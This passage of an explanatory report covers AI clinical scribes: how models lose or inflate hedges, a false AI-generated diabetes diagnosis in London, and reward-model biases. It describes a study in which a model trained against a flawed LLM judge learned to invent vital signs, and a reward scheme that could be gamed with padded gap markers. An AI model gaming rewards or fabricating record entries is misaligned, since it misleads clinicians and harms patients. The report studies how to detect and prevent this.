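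This probably isn't the whole explanation. Seeing the full report might also give a model more context for why a sentence is tentative. The judge also had to match each rewritten sentence to the original before comparing them, and nobody has checked that step against independent human ratings. Rates were higher for whole scientific abstracts, from 15.0% to 24.8%, and the models inflated the abstracts' claims 3 to 11 times as often as they deflated them.

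### Handoff summaries and patient versions

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested tasks closer to everyday hospital work. They collected 1,200 documents, including parts of discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program then picked out 9,184 pairs, each with a medical finding or condition and a cue, meaning the words that show its status. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", for example, the cue is "cannot be excluded". The program sorted the cues into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and something to check for.

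Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each wrote two new versions of every document, a short handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. They did this with a basic prompt and again with a "guarded" prompt, with instructions to add nothing and not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. The table gives the range across the three models. The last two columns are percentages of the conditions that the new version still mentioned.

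| Task and prompt | Condition still mentioned | Same level of certainty | Turned into a definite statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff summary, basic | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Handoff summary, guarded | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, basic | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, guarded | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

With the basic prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty for 34% to 46% of the conditions they still mentioned. The guarded prompt improved every model's results on both tasks, but the best result was only 62.5%. Results were worst in the versions written for patients, who are less able than clinicians to notice when a diagnosis sounds too definite.

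The models also dropped many conditions. With the basic prompt, only about 23% of the original pairs reached the handoff summary with their level of certainty unchanged. The rest aren't all errors, since a short summary has to leave things out, but the next clinician would see little of the original doubt.

Given a short passage and a condition, Gemini chose the right one of the five hedge levels 78.4% of the time, though it had the most difficulty with "possible". So misunderstanding hedges can't be the only reason it fails to keep them when rewriting.

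The measurements have several weaknesses. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the program's pairs and found 82% correct, so nearly a fifth of the labels may be wrong. Of the 9,184 pairs, 3,233 are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which aren't hedges. Negations may be easier to keep, which would make the models look better at preserving doubt than they are. But if the program failed to recognise reworded negations, the models would look worse. The main results don't separate negations from hedges, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

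The four published categories also add up to only 84% to 93%, depending on the model and prompt. They cover conditions that kept their level of certainty, became definite, moved partway towards certainty or became more doubtful, and Du and colleagues don't explain what happened to the rest. For these reasons, the study is better evidence that models often lose hedges than that they lose any particular percentage of them.

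Its rates are also higher than those from Belem and colleagues, whose models inflated the certainty of roughly 10% to 21% of the paraphrased X-ray sentences. The tasks explain some of the difference, since a summary has to cut words and a paraphrase doesn't. The samples also differ, since half of the X-ray sentences came from a set labelled certain. A loss rate between a quarter and two fifths seems a reasonable guess for a single rewrite of a hedged statement.

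### What a hedge is worth if it may disappear

The earlier calculation compared asserting a doubtful entry, omitting it and asking the signer. A writer can also include the entry with a hedge, but how much this helps depends on how often the hedge is still there when the record is reused.

As before, *p* is the probability that the entry is true, *a* the harm per use if it is false, and *n* the number of uses. Let *s* be the stripping rate, the probability that the hedge is missing when someone uses the entry. Let *h* be the burden of reading a hedge that survives, such as the time a doctor spends asking the patient about it.

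In each use, the hedge survives with probability 1 − *s*, and the reader pays *h*. With probability *s* it has gone. The reader then trusts the entry, which is false with probability 1 − *p* and in that case does harm *a*. The expected cost over all uses is:

*n*[(1 − *s*)*h* + *s*(1 − *p*)*a*]

With *s* = 0.4, *h* = 0.1, *p* = 0.95 and *a* = 10, the loss per use is 0.06 from reading surviving hedges plus 0.2 from relying on false entries, or 0.26 in total. Over 20 uses, the loss is 5.2. The table compares hedging with asserting the entry and with asking a signer who always answers correctly, which has a loss of 1.

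| Uses | Assert | Hedge | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.2 | 1 |

A hedge creates the least burden when people will use an entry only a few times. From the fourth use onwards, asking creates less, and by the twentieth the gap is large. Even if nobody ever removed the hedge, its burden would total 2 over twenty uses, because every reader would have to deal with a doubt that one question could have settled.

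But often nobody can answer the question, and the writer has to choose between hedging and asserting. Hedging does less harm whenever *h* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*a*, which is 0.5 here. The stripping rate doesn't affect this comparison unless every hedge disappears, because a stripped hedge leaves the reader no worse off than a plain assertion would. In the earlier penicillin example, the caller had a 10% chance of being allergic, and each use of a false label did 1 unit of harm. If *s* and *h* stay the same, a hedged entry would do 8.4 units of harm over twenty uses, compared with 18 for "Allergy: penicillin".

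By the same formula, some hedges aren't worth the time they take to read. If an entry is 99.5% likely to be true, the expected loss from asserting it is only 0.05 per use, less than the 0.1 lost to reading a hedge. An AI that added "possibly" to every entry would therefore make the record worse, even before readers learned to ignore the word.

The formula assumes that each reader has the same chance of finding the hedge. This would be about right if everyone worked from a fresh summary of the original entry. But if each summary is based on the previous one, once a hedge is dropped, no later reader sees it. With a 40% chance of losing it at each step, only about 8% of hedges would survive five rewrites, and the cost over twenty uses would be 9.4, nearly as high as if the entry had been written without a hedge. Software that summarises a record should therefore work from the original notes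 where it can.

In one way, these numbers still overstate how well hedges work, because they are calculated as if every reader who sees a hedge acts on it. They also don't account for summaries that omit the entry altogether, which the models tested by Du and colleagues often produced.

### Structured fields that can show doubt

A hedge is easier to preserve in a structured field than in a sentence. Software will normally copy the value "unconfirmed" from HL7's allergy format exactly, while a model that paraphrases "may have been allergic" can change it slightly each time. But the hedge is preserved only if the sender fills in this optional field and the receiving system reads it.

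US coding rules require coders to record whether each diagnosed condition on an inpatient claim was already present when the patient was admitted. They may leave the field blank only for conditions on an exempt list. The permitted answers include "yes", "no", "unknown" (the notes don't make it clear) and "clinically undetermined" (the doctor can't tell). The CDC wants coders to use "unknown" rarely and encourages them to ask the doctor instead.

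However, this field can express doubt only about when a condition began. If a doctor discharges someone with "probable pneumonia" that was already suspected on arrival, the coder enters the code for pneumonia and answers "yes" to whether it was present on admission. The coded record then shows that the patient definitely had pneumonia and had it on arrival, though the doctor was not sure of either.

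An AI that fills in both fields and free text should record any doubt in both, in case one is lost, and check that the two agree. Where a field has no value for doubt, the outpatient coding rule is a sensible model. The AI can enter what is established, such as the cough and the fever, and keep the suspected pneumonia in the text.

Neither study tested whether rewriting removes some kinds of hedge more often than others. A model might be less likely to drop "patient says someone may have told her in childhood" than a single word like "possible", because the longer phrase also contains facts about who said what. This is worth testing because longer hedges make notes slower to read.

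### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025, a London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025) reviewed the man's records for the *Fortune* article *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. They contained a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI", a tool from Anima Health that helps general practices process incoming documents.

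The man had been to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis, but the summary didn't mention it. It described chest pain and breathlessness from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes the year before, and several medicines with their doses. It gave the source of the document as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

This was a fabrication rather than a lost hedge, but it shows how an entry can have effects once it is on file. Nolan reports that the invitation was presumably based on the false summary, though nobody has published the steps that led to it. The summary hedged the invented heart disease with "likely" but stated the invented diabetes, the condition in the invitation, as a fact. Anyone who read the whole page would have been suspicious of Health City, but a system that searches only for a diabetes diagnosis would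 not check the hospital's address.

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, told Nolan that a staff member who summarises records had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but was then distracted and saved the original version by accident. Noble called this a one-off case of human error and said that staff must review every document before filing it. Anima Health didn't answer Nolan's questions.

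The man first assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day, a nurse doing a routine blood test asked about his diabetes, and they looked through his records together. Another NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never find out there was a problem.

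## Training a model to write cautiously for the record

The models that Belem and colleagues tested often changed a source's level of certainty even when instructed to preserve it. A developer can also train a model by rewarding drafts that handle doubt well until the model writes that way by default. The developer first has to decide what makes a draft good.

### What the model should learn

The table shows five habits a model would need, with invented examples from a consultation.

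| Habit | What happened | What the note should have |
|---|---|---|
| Support every statement | The doctor said "your blood pressure's fine" | "Blood pressure fine, according to doctor", with no figure |
| Keep the source's certainty | The doctor said "it might be a chest infection" | "Possible chest infection" |
| Show who said what | The patient mentioned a temperature of 39°C at home | "Patient reports 39°C at home", not listed as a measurement |
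| Mark gaps | The name of a drug was inaudible | "[Drug name not audible; signer to supply]" |
| Leave out chat | Nobody gave any advice about fluids | No advice about fluids |

A chatbot asked about a cough might reasonably suggest drinking plenty of fluids and seeing a doctor if things get worse. In a clinical note, the same words would look like advice the doctor had given. If the patient later became seriously ill, the file would wrongly show that the doctor had warned them.

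The model also has to keep some hedges and drop others. If a patient says "I might have had asthma as a child", the note should keep the "might" but leave out a chatbot's "I can't be certain, but", because a later reader couldn't tell whether the patient, the doctor or the software was unsure. A reward that counted cautious words would encourage both kinds of hedge.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

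OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025).

This rule has ranked low, however. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists expressing uncertainty and stating assumptions as guidelines in the February 2025 version, and avoiding factual errors as a user-level rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* place guidelines at the bottom of the order of authority as of September 2025, below instructions from developers and users. A company that built a scribe on an OpenAI model could therefore tell it to write plain, unhedged notes, provided no higher rule forbade it.

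In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification could matter for scribes, because a template with a heading for a physical examination implies that one took place.

The 2024 version also told models to support the different needs of "interactive chat and programmatic use". This distinction separates text for a person in a conversation from text for a program. A clinical note doesn't fit either category well, because many of its readers took no part in the conversation but are still people.

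Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists being truthful, calibrated and transparent among its standards of honesty. A calibrated model is only as confident as the evidence justifies. But *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that some models built for specialised uses "don't fully fit" the document. A hospital buying a scribe that runs on an Anthropic model would need to ask whether that model is one of them.

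OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". How closely a model follows such a framework depends largely on its training.

### How ordinary training discourages doubt

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject cautious answers, the reward model will tend to give those answers low scores.

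*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model scored plain statements, statements with confident wording, and statements with hedges. Plain statements averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. When people compared answers, they marked down hedges but didn't favour confident wording, which was slightly more common in the answers they rejected. This is bad for records because the reward model scores bare assertions like "Allergy: penicillin" highest.

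Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred wrong answers without a hedge to wrong answers with one. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction based on how the models represent uncertainty internally reduced the bias in all of them. It made them favour hedging more in general, but the strength of that preference also depended on how uncertain the model was.

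Training can also reward the appearance of completeness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and LLM judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. A clinical note with something under every heading is both structured and verbose, even if some of the contents are invented. When the reward models were retrained on extra examples in which the padded answer lost, their average miscalibration fell by only 6.9%.

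Penalising length to reduce padding could make hedging worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can push a model towards another, and that a length penalty removes hedges in particular. The paper didn't test the claim about hedges directly, and its experiments used one dataset and one reward model. The risk is still plausible for a hospital that wants shorter notes, because a phrase like "someone may have told her in childhood" is easy to cut.

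### A judge that rewarded invented vital signs

One experiment shows how this can go wrong in medical notes. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write notes from consultation transcripts. Five of the six researchers worked or interned at Abridge, the company whose scribe is at issue in the Sharp HealthCare lawsuit.

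An LLM judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness, giving up to two points for each of nine elements. One element was "Vital signs documented", and the judge's instructions didn't require that anybody had stated the vital signs.

In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the vital signs looked "completely normal" but gave no numbers. A model trained against this judge wrote a note with a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and other textbook figures. The judge gave it 18 out of 18. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model the researchers used as a reference, rated the note's quality at 0.5 out of 1 and counted six invented values and twelve unsupported claims.

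The researchers then tried to repair the judge before using it in training. GPT-5.6 Terra assessed eight notes, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used those assessments to rewrite the judge's instructions. In one version of the experiment, the eight notes were ordinary drafts from the untrained model. In the other, the researchers picked them by *envelope sampling*, a method for finding notes that are rare now but that training might make common.

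The researchers then trained the small model on pairs of its own notes to prefer the one the repaired judge scored higher. They ran the whole procedure three times and tested each trained model on 16 new consultations. The table shows the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs and the reference's average quality rating.

| Training updates | Invented signs, ordinary sample | Invented signs, envelope sample | Quality, ordinary sample | Quality, envelope sample |
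|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

After 32 updates the two versions looked the same, so a developer who tested only then would have seen nothing wrong. By 128 updates, nearly a fifth of the notes from the ordinary version had three or more invented vital signs. Meanwhile, the original judge's completeness score for that version had risen from 0.830 to 0.875, so a developer relying on that score would have thought the model was improving.

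Checking eight ordinary notes is unlikely to reveal this problem. If 1.6% of drafts have three or more invented vital signs, the chance of finding at least one such draft among eight is about 12%.

The rewritten instructions suggest another reason for the failure. One set based on ordinary notes forbade inventing vital signs, but a section with a false claim could generally still earn up to one point, while a section with no vital signs earned zero. A model could therefore score higher by inventing them than by leaving them out. The instructions based on envelope samples gave zero for any invented figure.

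### How envelope sampling picks notes

A judge's mistakes do most damage on the notes that training pushes the model towards. Before repairing the judge, nobody knows exactly which notes those will be. Envelope sampling therefore considers every judge reasonably close to the current one. For each possible note *x*, it finds the highest probability that a model trained on any of those judges would give to that note:

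*q*(*x*) = max *pᵣ*(*x*) / *Z*

Here *pᵣ*(*x*) is the probability of note *x* after training on judge *r*, and the maximum is over all judges. *Z* scales the results so they add up to 1, and *q*(*x*) is the chance of picking note *x* for review.

Suppose there are only two kinds of note and two plausible judges. Training on the first judge gives 90% honest notes and 10% with invented vital signs, while training on the second gives 30% and 70%. Envelope sampling takes the higher probability for each kind of note, 0.9 for honest and 0.7 for invented, and divides each by their sum, 1.6. It would therefore pick honest notes 56% of the time and invented ones 44%. A sample of eight notes would include at least one with invented vital signs about 99% of the time.

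This works only if the right standard is among the judges considered, which the researchers acknowledge that developers usually can't verify.

Nobody can list every possible note, so the researchers trained a trial model against the faulty judge and used it to generate notes. They kept most of these notes, favouring those to which the trial model gave a lower probability.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from using a trial model. When the researchers reviewed its notes without favouring the unlikely ones, 1 of 192 final notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 4 with envelope sampling and 29 with ordinary notes. Favouring unlikely notes helped more in simulations where the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts, because the trial model mostly produced the most overrated kind. A scribe company could start with the simpler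 method, having clinicians read a trial model's notes before training the real one.

### How strong this evidence is

No physician reviewed the notes. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the eight examples and also graded the final results, so any kind of error it misses would affect both. This matters more for the overall quality ratings than for invented numbers, which are fairly easy to check against a transcript.

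The counts are also small. The 19.8% represents 38 of 192 notes, 26 of them from one of the three runs. The 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 42.2%. The apparent improvement from 1.6% to 1.0% means very little, since it compares one note in 64 with two in 192. Repeating only the training, with the repaired judges from one run, narrowed the gap to 10 of 128 notes with envelope sampling versus 15 of 128 with ordinary notes.

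An earlier version of the experiment also supports the main result. It used older and mostly larger models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference, and tested 1,600 notes from each trained model. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs was 0.81% before training, 17.38% after repair with ordinary notes and 0.19% after repair with envelope samples. The envelope repair fixed this error, which the judge had been rewarding, but 65.3% of the notes written after it still contained some substantive fabrication, compared with 71.9% before training.

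Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the idea on trivia questions with known answers, so this result didn't rely on a model to determine the truth. Users suggested wrong answers, and the judge rewarded agreeing with them. The researchers calculated that training on this judge would raise the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 ordinary labels left the rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels lowered it to 2.1%.

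Even the better judge wouldn't teach a model to mark gaps. One published set of instructions from the envelope version gives zero points for both invented vital signs and a placeholder for them. That removes the reward for inventing figures, but it doesn't reward a model for writing "[figures not stated; signer to add]".

### Confidence in a fact and fidelity to a source

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models with the aim of matching their stated confidence to their real confidence. They estimate real confidence by having the model answer the same question repeatedly. The model counts as confident in a sentence if its other answers rarely contradict it.

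During training, the model gives each sentence a confidence score and earns a reward when the scores match this estimate. It also predicts how well they match, which is the "metacognitive" part. If an answer's scores match better than average, the researchers multiply that part of the training signal by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is 1 minus the squared error of the prediction. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2, and predicting a match of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5 gives 1.84. Another model then turns the scores into ordinary hedges.

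On a scale from 0 to 1, this training raised the match between stated and real confidence from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 0.77. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with this training but ended at 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains held across ten sets of questions, although the models had trained on only one. The trained Llama model still answered just 41% of questions correctly, so a model can report its confidence accurately and often be wrong.

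In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models at least use hedges consistently. Using "perhaps" at high confidence would be odd, but still informative if a model always did it. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, they found that a model's confidence when it used a given phrase often changed from one kind of task to another.

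Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If scribes behave similarly, "possible" and "probable" may not reliably mean different things in a note when the model chooses the words. However, the study covered answers to questions, and a scribe can often copy the doctor's own word.

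Both papers compare a model's words with the model's own confidence, but a record has to reflect how sure its source is. In the penicillin example, a model might be quite sure that the caller isn't allergic, because most people with such a history aren't. The note should still say that she doesn't know. If another patient insists that a vaccine gave them flu, the note should report this as the patient's firm belief, whatever the model thinks.

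Training a model to match its wording to its own confidence could reward it for inventing facts. If nobody in a consultation gives a blood pressure reading, a scribe might still write "120/80" every time it drafts the note. Because the drafts agree, the method would count the model as confident and the unhedged figure as faithful to that confidence.

A model should record its doubt about what the source contains. If a name in the recording could be either "Cetraben" or "cetirizine", the scribe should mark it as unclear and ask the signer.

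### An illustrative reward for writing records

A reward for record writing could build on *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if λ = 1, or more than 99% sure if λ = 100, a value suggested for medical diagnosis.

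A record has more ways to go wrong than a single answer does. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Part of the draft | Score |
|---|---|
| Supported fact with the right speaker and certainty | +1 |
| Supported fact with the wrong speaker or certainty | −2 |
| Important fact left out | −1 |
| Statement with no support in the source | −5 |
| Marked gap | +0.5 |

Suppose a doctor says that a patient's vital signs are "completely normal" without giving figures. The patient says an inhaler "might have helped", and the doctor plans a chest X-ray if the cough lasts another two weeks. One draft reads:

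> Blood pressure 120/80, heart rate 72. Inhaler effective. Chest X-ray ordered.

It has two invented figures (−10) and two facts with the wrong certainty (−4), and it leaves out the doctor's remark about the vital signs (−1). The total is −15. A careful draft would be:

> Vital signs normal, according to doctor [figures not stated; signer to add]. Patient says inhaler might have helped. Chest X-ray if cough lasts another two weeks.

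This has three supported facts and one marked gap, for a score of 3.5.

A model could easily game this reward. If it added ten more brackets to the careful draft, such as "[Travel not discussed]" and "[Pets not discussed]", the score would rise to 8.5. Every bracket would be true, but the doctor would be more likely to skip the one about the missing figures.

One remedy is to give points only for gaps on a list chosen in advance for that kind of note, and to deduct 0.25 for any other gap. The padded draft would then score 1, while the careful one would still score 3.5.

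Rewarding gaps also makes the model more reluctant to write down things it probably heard correctly. Suppose it is 90% sure that a patient said "amoxicillin", and the drug's name is on the list. Writing the name has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, so the model would do better to leave a gap, which scores 0.5. The reward raises how sure the model must be before it writes the name from 83% to about 92%. The higher threshold may be right for a drug but would be a nuisance for the date of a routine appointment.

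A false gap is harder to prevent. If the patient answered a question about allergies and the draft says "[Allergies not discussed]", the bracket is an unsupported statement and should lose the model 5 points. But LLM judges often overlook facts missing from a draft, and a judge that overlooked the patient's answer would give the model 0.5 points for the bracket. A developer could look for this problem by training a trial model on the reward and having clinicians compare its brackets with the recordings.

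## Checking AI-written records before and after they are filed

An LLM judge that overlooks missing facts is a problem in everyday use as well as in training. Few hospitals could pay doctors to compare every note with its transcript, so an LLM judge is the affordable way to check notes in bulk. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the census of three scribes, measured which errors these judges find.

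### What a judge can and can't see

The researchers copied complete notes and planted one error in each copy. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered something in 202. Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts in a note appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

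The researchers then tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it once, or ran it eight times and combined the answers.

Their main measure was *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows four of the designs.

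| What the judge checked, and how | Discrimination, added or altered | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

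The last two columns matter most in practice because a hospital has only one version of each note. Even the design with the best discrimination still flagged notes with an omission barely more often than complete ones.

This is likely because an omission gives the judge nothing to look up. The judge can search the transcript for warfarin if the note wrongly lists it, but nothing in the note prompts a search for a clindamycin allergy that was left out.

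Rewording the instructions, collecting more votes and having software rewrite the prompt mostly made the judge flag more of both complete and incomplete notes, or fewer of both. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions helped a little, raising detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without adding false alarms, though the judge was already flagging 12.1% of complete notes.

All these judges ran on the same OpenAI model. A Gemini judge did better on single notes, catching about 20% of notes with omissions while flagging fewer than 4% of complete ones. Omissions were still much harder for it to detect than additions.

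### Listing the facts first

A different procedure worked better:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another pass removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest by how much they matter.
3. For each remaining fact, a judge decides whether the note includes it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

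The model that writes the list has no access to the note, so it can't copy the note's omissions. The judge can then search the note to answer questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

The software rewriting the prompt had produced the same idea. Its best prompt told the judge to list the facts and then check each one, but the researchers had allowed the judge only a short answer and no reasoning. When they allowed it to reason, the judge became the best detector in the study with the same prompt.

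| | Four-step check | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single prompt catches more errors and costs about a tenth as much, but a doctor who gets only a low score has to search the whole note for the problem, whereas a specific message such as "Clindamycin allergy missing" takes seconds to check.

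It also matters that the software acts on individual facts. If it averaged the answers instead, complete notes would score 95.3% for coverage and notes with an omission would score 92.9%, because one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes the average.

Both methods did poorly when a fact was missing from its main place in a note but still appeared elsewhere in it. The four-step check caught none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt caught four. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

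An invented statement doesn't remove anything from the list, so the four-step check is also worse than an ordinary judge at finding fabrications, and a hospital would need to run both.

### Results on real scribes' notes

The researchers then tried both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in the census, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 with no confirmed error. The four-step check flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission and 44.2% of the others.

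False alarms rose because real notes leave out many things. Some of these alarms were probably genuine omissions that the census's strict panel had dismissed. When the four-step check flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it identified that omission about three quarters of the time.

After the researchers set a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. About 15% of the notes in the census had a confirmed omission. At these rates, a hospital checking 1,000 notes would get about 50 correct flags and 44 false ones, and would miss about 104 notes with omissions. The check is therefore useful for choosing notes for a doctor to reread, but passing it is weak evidence that a note has no omissions.

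The researchers who designed the four-step check sell evaluation tools, but the check's basic idea has some outside support. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts themselves, and several models voted on whether each summary included them. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, the models' agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert.

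Software can also try to add facts that a draft left out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* describes a system that lists the medical concepts in a transcript, finds those missing from the draft and prompts a model to add them. With this system, the notes captured up to 7 percentage points more of the content that clinicians had documented. But the model had to add every listed item that the transcript supported, important or not, which could make notes tedious to read.

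### Checking a note against the patient's record

A checker can also compare a draft with the rest of the patient's file. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that splits a text into short statements and searches the patient's record for facts relevant to each. A judge then labels each statement supported, not supported or not addressed.

In one example, an AI summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient was put on a breathing tube. The checker found nursing notes showing that the tube was for a procedure and marked the statement unsupported. It also reported that nothing in the record mentioned the vomiting described in the summary.

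To test the checker, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians judging each statement. Fox and colleagues report in the published version of the study that the checker's best configuration agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on 93.2% of statements. The clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%.

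These figures are impressive, but most of the statements were true, so they are a weaker measure of how well the checker finds false ones. The clinicians also had trouble identifying false statements. They agreed only 31% to 34% of the time on statements that at least one of them considered unsupported. Agreement is bound to be lower on statements that somebody doubted, but a checker still can't learn much from doctors' judgments when the doctors disagree this often.

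The checker starts from statements in the draft, so it can't find omissions. It also treats the patient's existing record as true. If "Allergy: penicillin" is on file, the checker will approve every new note that repeats it, whether or not the patient is allergic. The checker could help keep a draft consistent with the file, but someone still has to compare the draft with what was said at the visit.

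### Poor answer keys and unreliable scales

Many tests score an AI note by how closely it matches the clinician's own note of the same visit. But clinicians choose what to write down, and in the rehabilitation sessions studied in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, therapists wrote about one word for every thirteen spoken.

A scribe can therefore lose points for including something true that the therapist left out, or for "omitting" something the therapist saw but never said aloud. If the clinician's note states a suspected diagnosis as definite, a scribe that records it as suspected will appear to be wrong.

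Raters use the PDQI-9, the scale behind the Veterans Health Administration comparison, to score a note on nine qualities, but their scores may not agree. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which pairs of raters scored 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a note's score depended mostly on who rated it.

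Averages over many raters are more dependable, so this doesn't invalidate the veterans' study, which used thirty. But a hospital shouldn't accept or reject a scribe based on a score of 38 out of 45 from only two doctors.

Newer work is more encouraging. *Artificial Authority* describes the PDSQI-9, a version of the scale for summaries of patient records. An AI judge's scores on it agreed closely with clinicians' (0.82, where 1 is perfect), and the judge took 22 seconds per summary instead of about ten minutes. But a summary with a good overall score can still contain one dangerous error. Fox and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation in which agreement between raters changed when the researchers converted five-point ratings to three-point ones.

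### A test plan

A hospital can avoid both problems by scripting its own test consultations. Whoever writes the script knows what the note should contain, so the hospital can check the AI's note against the script.

Suppose a hospital writes 100 short scripts and has staff record them in ordinary rooms, with a range of accents. Each script includes something that scribes are known to mishandle:

| Difficulty | On the recording | What the note should have | Likely failure |
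|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible answer | A door slams as the patient answers a question about allergies | "[Answer about allergies not audible; signer to confirm]" | "No known allergies" |
| Retracted order | "We'll do an ECG. Actually no, you had one last week." | No ECG ordered | "ECG ordered" |
| Telephone examination | A caller describes a rash on her arm | "Patient reports rash on arm" | "On examination: rash on arm" |
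| Doubtful history | "Someone may have told me I was allergic to penicillin" | The patient's doubt, in both the text and the allergy field | "Allergy: penicillin" |

The hospital should run the recordings itself and keep the first note the scribe produces, a safeguard that Ontario's tests lacked. It should also keep some scripts secret, or a vendor could tune its product to pass them.

Reviewers then score fabrications, omissions, certainty and marked gaps separately. In the invented results below, 25 of the 100 scripts contain something the scribe should mark as a gap.

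| | Before an update | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a fabrication | 4 | 14 |
| Notes with an omission | 20 | 9 |
| Notes with the wrong certainty | 12 | 11 |
| Gaps correctly marked, out of 25 | 18 | 8 |

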